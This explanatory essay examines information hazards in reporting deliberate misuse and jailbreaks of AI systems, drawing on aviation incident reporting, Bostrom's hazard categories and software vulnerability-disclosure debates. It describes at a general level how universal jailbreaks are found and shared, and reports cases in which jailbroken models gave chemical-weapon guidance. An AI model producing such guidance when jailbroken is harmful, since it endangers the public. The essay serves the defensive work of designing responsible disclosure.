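# Information hazards in reporting deliberate misuse and jailbreaks of AI systems

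## How reports of deliberate misuse differ from reports of honest error

Incident reporting means recording what went wrong in a risky activity so that other people can avoid it. Airlines and hospitals have done it for decades, mainly for honest mistakes such as a misunderstood radio call or a wrong dose. AI companies, researchers and regulators are now building similar systems for AI, where many incidents involve an attacker. *Deliberate misuse* is the use of an AI system by someone who intends a harmful or forbidden result. A *jailbreak* is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *misuse report* is an account of either, written so that others can learn from it.

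Explaining an attack can help someone repeat it, so people disagree about who should see misuse reports and when. Some would publish the reports in full. Others would first tell whoever can fix the weakness, then inform the public after a fix or an agreed delay. A third group would show the details only to vetted readers. Several proposals for AI start from a reporting model that aviation developed for people who had made mistakes, which leaves out people who acted deliberately.

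### A confidential report in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same spot and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and this account comes from an anniversary issue of its newsletter, NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

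The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, so NASA has received and processed the reports since April 1976, over 2.3 million in total. Anyone may file one. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, about 70% came from pilots, and most of the rest came from flight attendants, air traffic controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

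A reporter fills in a form with an identification strip at the top for name, address and telephone number, and space below for a free account of the event. On NASA's *General Form*, that account should cover the chain of events, the contributing factors, the reporter's own perceptions and decisions, and what the reporter believes "really caused the problem". According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved and, according to NASA's *UAS Safety* page for drone operators, make dates, times and places more general. Finally, they destroy the original report.

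The reporter gets two protections. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR) forbids the FAA from using the report in any enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it offers a waiver, described in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (Advisory Circular 00-46F, 2021). The agency may still record a finding of violation, but it does not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot filed the report within ten days, has no violation on record from the previous five years, and broke the rule inadvertently.

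The system's output is public. Analysts have sent more than 8,150 alerts about urgent hazards to those with the authority to correct them. A monthly newsletter prints excerpts from reports and explains their lessons, and is read over 1.5 million times a year. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data, but anyone can read those that do, including the reporters' own narratives.

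### What the programme leaves out

The bargain covers mistakes. NASA prints an instruction at the top of the form not to use it for accidents or criminal activities, and under section 91.25 both are "wholly excluded" from the programme. If someone reports a crime anyway, NASA sends the report to the Department of Justice and the FAA. It sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and to the FAA. Under the FAA circular, NASA does not remove the names from either kind of report.

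Reporting gives only partial protection for deliberate violations that are neither crimes nor accidents. A pilot who knowingly flies below a minimum altitude can file a report, and the FAA cannot use that report as evidence, but the pilot loses the waiver of penalty. If a controller noticed the flight, the FAA can impose the full penalty, and its circular lists deliberateness among the factors it weighs in choosing a penalty.

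Hospitals draw much the same line. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, modelled its programme on aviation's and aimed it at "inadvertent harm", according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *VA's Approach to Patient Safety*. Its investigators looked for weaknesses in the system and avoided blaming individuals, except for intentionally unsafe acts: crimes, purposefully unsafe care, acts related to alcohol or drugs, and abuse of patients. The center's *Starting Point*, a set of computer screens for teams looking for root causes, included an early question to identify such cases, which were outside the programme's scope and went to other administrators. The federal rule on patient-safety records, also in eCFR, keeps those records confidential but lets a court release one for a criminal proceeding. A judge must first examine the record in private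 and find that it contains evidence of a crime that is relevant to the case and not reasonably available elsewhere.

The hospital programme was stricter than ASRS because it sent every intentionally unsafe act elsewhere. ASRS accepts reports in confidence from pilots who broke a rule on purpose, as long as no crime or accident was involved. Neither programme was designed for reports from people who commit crimes, and both pass such cases to someone else.

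### Two assumptions that fail when there is an attacker

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) depends on people being willing to report events they caused. They usually know the most about what happened, including how the crew interpreted what they heard and why the wrong altitude seemed right. A pilot frightened by a mistake has good reason to share this once the threat of punishment is gone. Someone who attacks an AI system knows just as much about the attack, but wants the method to keep working and wants to avoid being identified. Immunity would do little to change that, and few people would want to offer it. Someone else, such as a developer reviewing logs, a victim or an outside researcher, therefore has to write the report and infer much of what an ASRS analyst could learn by phoning the person who reported the event.

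The aviation model fits defenders better, because they can be reluctant to report. A company that discloses an attack on its product may look careless. For this reason, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the systems that should surround AI programs able to act on their own, suggests confidential reporting like aviation's. It also warns that attackers could file reports themselves to distract regulators from real incidents, a warning with no obvious parallel in the ASRS rules.

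Aviation reporting also assumes that readers won't use the reports to cause harm. NASA can publish its narratives because knowing about a misunderstanding like the one on Flight 514 is useful only for avoiding it. Aviation handles information about security threats, such as hijacking, through separate channels. A description of a jailbreak, however, is as useful to the person who wants to use it as to the engineer who wants to block it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented an online form that can send one report of an AI flaw to several companies and databases at once. They warned that any central collection of such reports could become a target for attackers looking for unfixed weaknesses. Partly for that reason, their own system keeps no central store.

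### Four kinds of event

How badly the two assumptions fail depends on what happened. Longpre and colleagues distinguish a *flaw*, a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a safety or security policy, from an *incident*, a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Their form has separate questions about whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The answers vary independently, but the phrase "AI misuse" tends to obscure the difference between them. It is useful to distinguish four cases.

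When a researcher finds a jailbreak, no attacker has acted yet, and the researcher usually wants to tell someone. The difficulty is mostly practical. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems existed, or could not tell which one applied to their case. When a flaw affects several companies' models, the finder has to fill in a different form for each. Legal protection for people who report flaws is a further problem. Because the finder built the jailbreak and knows exactly how it works, these reports are likely to be the most complete, and careless ones reveal the most.

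When a jailbreak is circulating among users, at least some people already have the information. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that monitored online communities for jailbreaks, found that 42.9% of those it collected first appeared on Discord, a chat platform. Many of the people who try jailbreaks are no danger to anyone. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, and about a quarter had tried a jailbreak, often out of curiosity, for fun or to get information. The survey was conducted in mid-2024 and defined jailbreaking broadly. It asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and then whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway, so someone who merely rephrased a request could count. Some jailbreaks serve a public purpose. *Ignore All Previous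 Instructions* (2026) describes social media users who try to override the instructions of suspected bots to expose them as automated. A report that someone jailbroke a model therefore shows that its safeguards were bypassed, but establishing misuse also requires evidence of the person's purpose.

Some misuse needs no jailbreak. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for a polite business letter in fluent English and send it to a thousand victims. The same letter would be harmless from an honest sender, so the model did nothing its developer forbade, and there is no broken safeguard to repair. The developer can still learn how the fraudster combined ordinary requests and what in the account's behaviour might have revealed the scheme.

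**Misuse that caused harm** overlaps with the other cases, because the attacker may or may not have used a jailbreak, and may have learned it from a researcher or a chat group. It differs in that there are victims, and the police and courts often have an interest in the evidence. In aviation, it would fall under the exclusion for crimes and perhaps also the one for accidents. Reporting it can also be dangerous for the reporter. Longpre and colleagues point out that where a model has produced sexual images of children, possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be illegal. Their form asks about this at the outset and directs the reporter to the proper authorities without accepting the material.

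### The hazards in a misuse report

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A supposed jailbreak that does not work may waste people's time, but it is not an information hazard in this sense because the claim that it works is false.

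Bostrom classifies information hazards by the form in which the information travels and by the kind of harm that results. The harm from a misuse report is mostly what he calls *enemy hazard*, in which an adversary learns something and becomes stronger. The forms are more useful for deciding what to put in the report, and four of his six are directly relevant to that decision.

A *data hazard* is a risk from specific, detailed information, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In a misuse report, the exact text of the attack poses this risk, together with any code or settings it needs. The model's answer often does too, though this is less obvious. If a report proves that a jailbreak worked by reproducing real instructions for something dangerous, those instructions remain usable even after the developer blocks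 the jailbreak. Publishing the attack text is riskier when it is a *universal jailbreak*, because the same text works across many forbidden requests.

An *idea hazard* doesn't require such detail. Bostrom argues that the general idea may be enough to guide a suitably prepared reader, and that sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. A report might omit every prompt and still reveal, in one sentence, what sort of disguise got a forbidden request past the safeguards. Even if it omits that too, and includes only the fact that a small team broke a certain model's protections in an afternoon, a competent attacker who reads it learns that the effort is likely to be worthwhile.

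Repeating a jailbreak that is already circulating may still do harm, through what Bostrom calls *attention hazard*. An adversary faces a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor, and anyone who points to the potent ones shortens the search. By this reasoning, a table that ranks known jailbreaks by success rate is more hazardous than the scattered public posts from which it was compiled. Hiding information can also draw attention to it, as when a visibly blacked-out paragraph in a misuse report shows attackers where to look. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

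The last of the four, *template hazard*, is the most loosely defined in Bostrom's paper. It covers things people can copy without written instructions, such as the way a firm organises its work, which a rival might copy, or the conduct of a bad role model. In a misuse report, the template is the way the attacker ran the operation, including which tasks went to the model and which to people, the order of the tasks, and how one step led to the next. For misuse without a jailbreak, this may be the only serious hazard, because no single prompt in the fraudster's history is worth copying. NASA asks its reporters for similar information under the heading "chain of events".

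Bostrom catalogues ways that information can do harm, but deliberately does not estimate how often each occurs or weigh it against the benefits of openness. He adds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. Someone writing a misuse report can use his categories to identify the risk in it, but not to judge whether that risk is large enough to justify cutting anything.

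### Why removing names does not help

NASA's analysts de-identify a report by returning the identification strip, deleting the reporter's name and employer, making the date less precise and destroying the original. If they did this to a report of a working jailbreak, it would still contain a prompt that works. Deleting the name of the AI product as well would offer little protection, because a reader could try the prompt on each of the leading models. It would also remove information that developers need. Those whom Longpre and colleagues consulted must know the model, its version and how the user accessed it before they can fix anything.

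De-identification solves a different problem, so none of this is a defect in it. Bostrom uses a separate term, *embarrassment hazard*, for the distress or damage to reputation that people suffer when facts about themselves come out, which he says can suppress frank discussion. He cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, whose members voiced less dissent once it began to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings. The returned strip addresses this worry and, by design, leaves the account of what happened intact. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* page describes the narratives as an "exceptionally rich source of information". In a misuse report, that narrative contains the data, the idea and the template, so removing names could at most deny an attacker some fame, and only if the attacker's own name is among them.

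Proposals for AI reporting have so far borrowed aviation's remedies, largely for the same reasons that aviation uses them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends anonymisation, aggregation and access control so that companies can share security incidents without exposing proprietary or sensitive operational information. Anonymisation does nothing about the four hazards, but access control might reduce them considerably, even though the agenda recommends it to protect companies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents involving AI agents, cites the European Union's aviation rules as proof that a duty to report can coexist with fair treatment of the reporter. It departs from the ASRS model on an important point by excluding narrative text from standard reports to protect privacy, and by using categories broad enough that each contains a fair number of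 cases. These changes would remove the prompt and the chain of events along with the personal details, but they would also remove the narrative, which is the part of an aviation report from which other pilots learn the most.

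## The case for publishing misuse reports in full

The argument for publishing everything rests on four claims. Attackers often know the method already, so secrecy mostly keeps it from other people. There are too many defenders to tell privately. Companies fix the weaknesses the public hears about and neglect the rest. And outsiders can check a company's work only if they can read the evidence. All four claims come from cryptography and computer security, where people debated them for decades before the first chatbot jailbreaks.

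### From ciphers to software

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. Only the key, a secret shared by the correspondents, has to stay hidden. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized this principle as "the enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs advised designers to plan as if the enemy knew the method, but this doesn't settle whether anyone should publish it. Applied to AI, his principle implies that a safeguard is weak if it works only until people learn of the attack. Today's safeguards are weak by that standard. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, could still jailbreak every leading model. But developers can't replace weak safeguards immediately, and the principle doesn't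 cover what to publish in the meantime.

Computer security turned the assumption into a practice called *full disclosure*, which means publishing the complete details of a software flaw, for everyone, as early as possible. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an email list that published flaws whether or not the software's maker had responded. Elias Levy, who later moderated the list, recalled that makers weren't producing fixes at the time, so the list concentrated on how to repair the software without them. By February 2000 it had over 40,000 subscribers. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and argued that researchers should stop arming hackers. A month later the cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that Microsoft was leading a campaign to restrict information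 about flaws.

Schneier argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that secrecy makes sense only if hackers can't find flaws on their own and companies will spend money fixing flaws that nobody knows about. He thought both assumptions were false, the second for economic reasons. A flaw hurts a program's users much more than it hurts the company that sells it, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. Users who want a fix therefore have to make that problem worse.

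Schneier supported this with a short history. At first, researchers sent details to companies privately, and the companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but kept the details back, and companies dismissed it as "theoretical". Companies started issuing fixes only when researchers published everything. Schneier accepted that giving a company a head start had since become normal and was a good idea, but he thought it worked only because full disclosure remained the threat. This is a participant's recollection, with no figures, but it gives some reason to doubt that a vague misuse report will be enough, because a company can call an unexplained jailbreak theoretical too.

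### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Like Schneier, programmers often say that there is no security through obscurity, but soldiers believe in secrecy, as in the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships." Peter Swire, a law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when each view is right in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes in detail. His model considers how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them. Together, these two factors give four situations.

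| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: facts that anyone can look up | Open source: the design of a standard encryption system |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: where a base has hidden its traps | Information sharing: intelligence passed between the FBI and the CIA |

Whether secrecy works depends largely on how often the attacker can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall will walk round it and may tell others where it is. So hiding works best when attackers get one attempt, learn little from it and can't share what they learn. Attackers on mass-market software can try thousands of times at almost no cost, see at once what works and post it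 online. Swire compared them to video game players, who share the secrets of a new game almost as soon as it comes out. Jailbreaking a public chatbot is much the same, because a user can try one wording after another, read the result immediately and share it.

Swire also explained why a software company can't warn its customers in secret. Even if Microsoft tried to tell only authorised technicians about a flaw in its email program, thousands or millions of people would need the information to apply the fix, and it would leak. According to the synopsis, he concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use a system, there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. It mainly helps attackers when the defenders can prove who they are and follow orders, as in an army.

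One of Swire's exceptions is important for misuse reports. A hidden camera, unlike a pit, can work many times without attackers learning where it is. In a misuse report, the equivalent is how the developer noticed the attacker, such as the pattern of activity that gave a fraudster away. Publishing that could deprive the developer of its best means of catching the next one. Even a strong argument for publishing the attack therefore doesn't justify publishing how it was detected.

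The model requires an estimate of what attackers know, which is hard to get. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, praised the paper but thought Swire had underestimated this difficulty. Defenders who underestimate what attackers know will wrongly assume that a flaw is safe for weeks. Shostack described three markets for information about flaws: a public one, one restricted to trusted organisations, and an underground one. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the underground market works. Swire replied that if attackers can manage with rough information, there is less reason to withhold it from everyone else.

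Swire had also posted his paper to a mailing list of full-disclosure supporters. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he told them that his question was how far Kerckhoffs's assumption could be generalised. Barry Fitzgerald, a critic on the list, objected that Swire had misread them. Fitzgerald wrote that supporters of openness were talking about programs that people had received and should be able to change, and that nobody was claiming a right to the designs of a missile. AI models fall into both of Fitzgerald's categories, since some companies let people download a model and others only let them use it over the internet.

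Companies may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to safety. Swire's 2006 sequel, outlined in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes between secrecy meant to protect a system and secrecy meant to beat competitors. A company acting on both motives may hide more than is best for everyone.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics answered with the arguments of the full-disclosure movement. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) used the episode to ask whether lessons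 about software flaws apply to AI research. Their framework breaks Swire's two variables into smaller parts.

How much a report helps attackers depends first on what they would know without it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. An attacker might discover the method independently or get it from another attacker. Researchers often add that somebody else will publish it soon, or that similar work is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision because every team could make the same excuse. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

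They then consider what attackers could do with the publication. Some will never read it or won't understand it. For others, it may contain everything they need, or they may still need money, equipment and further knowledge. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, as when the design of a detector shows people how to evade it. The readers who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", which means they are skilled enough to use the information but not to find it themselves. The zone extends to beginners when the information takes almost no skill to use, as with ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw. The same applies to the text of a jailbreak, because a reader only has to copy it.

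Defenders may also know already, in which case a warning adds nothing. If they don't, the benefit of telling them depends on how many more people will start work on a solution and on whether an effective one exists. An effective solution is less likely if the weakness is fundamental to the system rather than superficial, if defenders can't detect the attack, or if the attack would overwhelm any defence. The solution also has to reach the people who need it, which is easier if one organisation can impose it centrally than if millions of people must change what they do. The greater the possible harm, the more these factors matter, whether they favour a warning or count against it.

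Ordinary software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Uranium enrichment does even worse, because publishing a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

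Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble locks more than software. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few people would want to lose it. A program that detected artificial voices might have to monitor private calls, and attackers could train their own systems to get past it. Large technology companies, with their many AI researchers, had probably also found the relevant insights themselves, so publication would teach them less. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, and added that the general benefits of open science might still outweigh the harm.

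They were writing before jailbreaks became a public concern, and their main reason for doubt applies only partly to jailbreaks. A company that runs its model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once, as the owner of a website can. In that respect a jailbreak is more like a software flaw than like a cloned voice. The comparison fails if the company blocks one wording and a slight variation still works, or if people have already downloaded the model. Fixing the safeguard also does nothing about dangerous instructions that the model has already given out.

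### A jailbreak already on open forums

When a jailbreak is circulating on open forums, printing it in a misuse report does little to help the many attackers who already have it. It may still help people who don't follow the forums, or who didn't know which of the many posted jailbreaks was worth trying (Bostrom's attention hazard).

The developer can read the forums too, and if both sides already have the text, the case belongs in the public-domain corner of Swire's table, where one more copy makes little difference. The report is then useful for its analysis and for reaching people who weren't following the forums: makers of other models, companies that build products on them, and academics. There are many of them and nobody has a complete list, so the claim that defenders can't all be told privately is most convincing here.

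Outsiders can also check on the company by testing whether the exact text still works on the next version of the model. Publicity might push the company to act, though if the jailbreak has circulated for months without a fix, ignorance is probably not the reason. All four claims hold reasonably well, and the case for printing the text is strong unless the jailbreak extracts something catastrophic.

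### An unpublished jailbreak that helps with biological weapons

If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that can be used to get help with biological weapons and tells nobody, attackers might still find it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. But safeguards against biological misuse are stronger than most. According to Davies, breaking them took about five hours in late 2025, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. These figures don't measure how often two people find the same jailbreak.

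Even if experts could find the information themselves, publication would give it to people who couldn't, and those are the readers in the Goldilocks zone. They would still need materials and laboratory skill to turn written instructions into a weapon. That reduces the danger, but the potential harm is so large that helping a few capable people could outweigh a lot of convenience to defenders.

Only the companies whose models are affected can block the jailbreak, and a researcher can identify them, so the claim that defenders are too numerous to tell privately is mostly wrong here. Disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders, which puts it in the information-sharing corner of Swire's table, where the aim is to tell the right people and no one else. Private disclosure is harder for downloadable models, because the people running copies are scattered and the maker may not know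 who they are.

Schneier's complaint about companies is much more persuasive. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe two arrangements at Anthropic. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the company accepts reports only from approved participants, who must keep even fixed jailbreaks secret unless it consents. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model because of its cyber capabilities. This supports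 Schneier's belief that companies respond to pressure, although the pressure here came from a government and didn't require anyone to publish a prompt.

Outsiders also still have trouble checking the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in grading them low. Yet a member of the public could confirm this jailbreak only by making the model produce weapons advice, and most readers couldn't judge whether the advice was right. A few specialists could do the checking. Full publication is hard to defend here, even though two of the arguments for it, about neglectful companies and outside scrutiny, are sound.

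### What supporters of openness still withhold

Recent writers who favour openness mostly seem to accept this distinction. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a guide for researchers who study attacks on language systems, recommends releasing working attack code where appropriate. It argues that malicious hackers will always find time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are short of time and need clear material. A column in the trade publication SC Media similarly argues that publishing code that exploits software flaws is still justified even though AI has made attackers faster. But the guide also tells researchers to contact the affected companies 60 to 90 days before publishing, and to explain why if they withhold the code.

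*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives similar reasons for publishing JailbreakBench, a benchmark of how well models resist jailbreaks: most attack code is already public, and developers can train models on known jailbreaks to make them more robust. The benchmark's creators shared their jailbreaks and results with leading AI companies before making the work public. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) calls full disclosure essential because similar methods are already public, but restricts its specific jailbreak templates to verified researchers.

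Researchers who consider a jailbreak technique already public can still disagree about whether to publish the prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports successful jailbreaks of commercial models but omits the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. Its author thought publishing them would help attackers without much benefit to research, and saw no need to notify the companies because the general techniques were well known. *Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces a jailbreak and names its creator, who had publicly taken credit for it. According to its ethics statement, the text circulates freely among jailbreakers but is little studied elsewhere, and the analysis was impossible without quoting it.

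Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the "somebody else will publish it" excuse applies more strongly to new attacks than to *Blind Compliance*, because reprinting a text that is already circulating adds no new attack. A new prompt does add one, even if it uses a familiar technique. The addition may look small to the team publishing it, but if every team reasons that way, the additions accumulate. *ADVERSA* publishes the category but withholds the wording, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's rule better.

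Some jailbreakers publish their methods in full on the social network X as soon as they find them. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Shayne Longpre, who with more than 30 other researchers wants a way to disclose AI flaws publicly, criticises them for leaving models and users at risk. He objects equally to telling only one company about a flaw that affects several. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think some jailbreakers post on X because the official programmes would silence them indefinitely. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed, but want the full prompts and harmful answers to stay confidential.

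## The case for coordinated disclosure after a delay

Software companies and security researchers have long used *coordinated disclosure*, a compromise between publishing an attack in full and hiding it forever. Whoever finds a weakness tells those who can fix it, waits, and then tells the public. During the waiting period, called an *embargo*, everyone who knows about the weakness agrees to stay silent. Supporters want the pressure and the lessons that publication brings, without giving attackers a weakness that nobody has repaired. Whether the compromise suits misuse reports depends largely on what happens during the embargo and who can end it.

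### From discovery to public notice

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Its *CVD Guide* describes the work as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the people who need it, and disclosing the flaws and their remedies, including to the public.

CERT/CC divides a typical case into six steps. A researcher discovers a flaw, then reports it privately to the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator if necessary. An analyst confirms that the report is accurate and ranks its urgency against other reports. The company develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The public then learns of the flaw and the remedy together, and users apply the remedy. If all goes well, users can protect themselves by the time attackers read about the flaw.

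CERT/CC adapted these steps from ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard for how companies handle reports internally. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how companies deal with outsiders, including how to receive reports and publish notices. ISO (2018) issued the current edition of ISO/IEC 29147 and confirmed it in 2024. It is meant for companies that choose to practise disclosure, so it offers little to a researcher whose emails go unanswered.

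Along with the notice, the flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people can refer to it unambiguously. Large companies such as Microsoft and Google issue numbers for their own products. If a company doesn't respond, the researcher can get a number from an independent issuer and publish without the company's cooperation, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

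CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) shows how much detail a public notice can include. Several Mac programs compared file names differently from the file system, so an attacker could bypass their checks and overwrite protected files. CERT/CC explained the cause, gave an example of a spelling that exposes it and listed the possible damage. Publishing this is easier to defend because several of the makers had already issued patches.

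### Why there is a deadline

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it, whether or not a patch was ready. Before the team existed, its researchers had spent over a decade letting companies choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). A company has little reason to hurry if it believes only the finder knows about a flaw, but attackers regularly find the same flaws.

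By July 2025 Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under this deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One company responded 40% faster after seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison to companies that faced no deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to companies, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, *SoK* (2026) found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Companies seem to work to the deadline, although the sample covers only flaws that they eventually fixed.

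To keep its deadlines credible, Project Zero occasionally publishes a flaw that users can't yet patch. The team argued that this hardly helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one of the several flaws an attack requires, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have managed without the report. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

That argument applies poorly to jailbreaks. Anyone who has the text of a jailbreak can use it without further skill, and Project Zero itself noted that opportunistic attackers prefer published flaws that take little extra work to exploit. Publishing an unfixed jailbreak would therefore do more harm than publishing a typical software flaw. Companies may also doubt that a responsible researcher would publish one, which weakens the threat of publication.

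Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Until November 2026, Project Zero allowed 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would now publish 90 days after its report, regardless of when a patch appeared. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo, and it lets them work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The extra 30 days therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

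The team is phasing in the change because companies warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. Some companies might also stop trying if they faced a deadline they couldn't meet. This position is more cautious than the team's earlier claim that publishing unfixed flaws makes little difference.

Three days after Silvanovich's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for all others. Silvanovich had rejected severity as a basis for disclosure decisions because it affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's rule puts the most pressure on companies to fix the flaws that could do the most damage. But if a company misses the deadline, the most dangerous details also come out soonest,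 which would be the wrong order for a jailbreak that helps with weapons.

Even Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions when publication would probably cause harm on a huge scale and a delay would help prevent it. The team has granted five in 12 years, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors that it kept secret for 216 days. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could qualify if the AI company was making progress on a fix. If the company was ignoring the report, more delay would achieve little, but publication might not achieve much either.

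An arrangement that Willis (2025) introduced at Project Zero could help with such cases. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the name of the company, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis argued that this doesn't help attackers, since everyone expects complex software to have flaws.

Much the same is true of jailbreaks, because testers can still break every leading model. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a public list of reports and dates, but outsiders could use it to see how long the company took to act. The list would have included the report that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, which received only an automated reply. Entries would have to be vague about their subject, though. An entry announcing a universal jailbreak for nerve agents would be an idea hazard, in Bostrom's sense, because attackers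 would learn from it that the effort can succeed.

### When several companies share a weakness

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, and the finder may not know whom to tell. In software, a coordinator can handle the report. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how the center checks a report, decides whether to accept it and contacts the companies. The center turns away some valid reports because they are minor or it lacks the staff. The companies it contacts can log in to a shared website to read the report.

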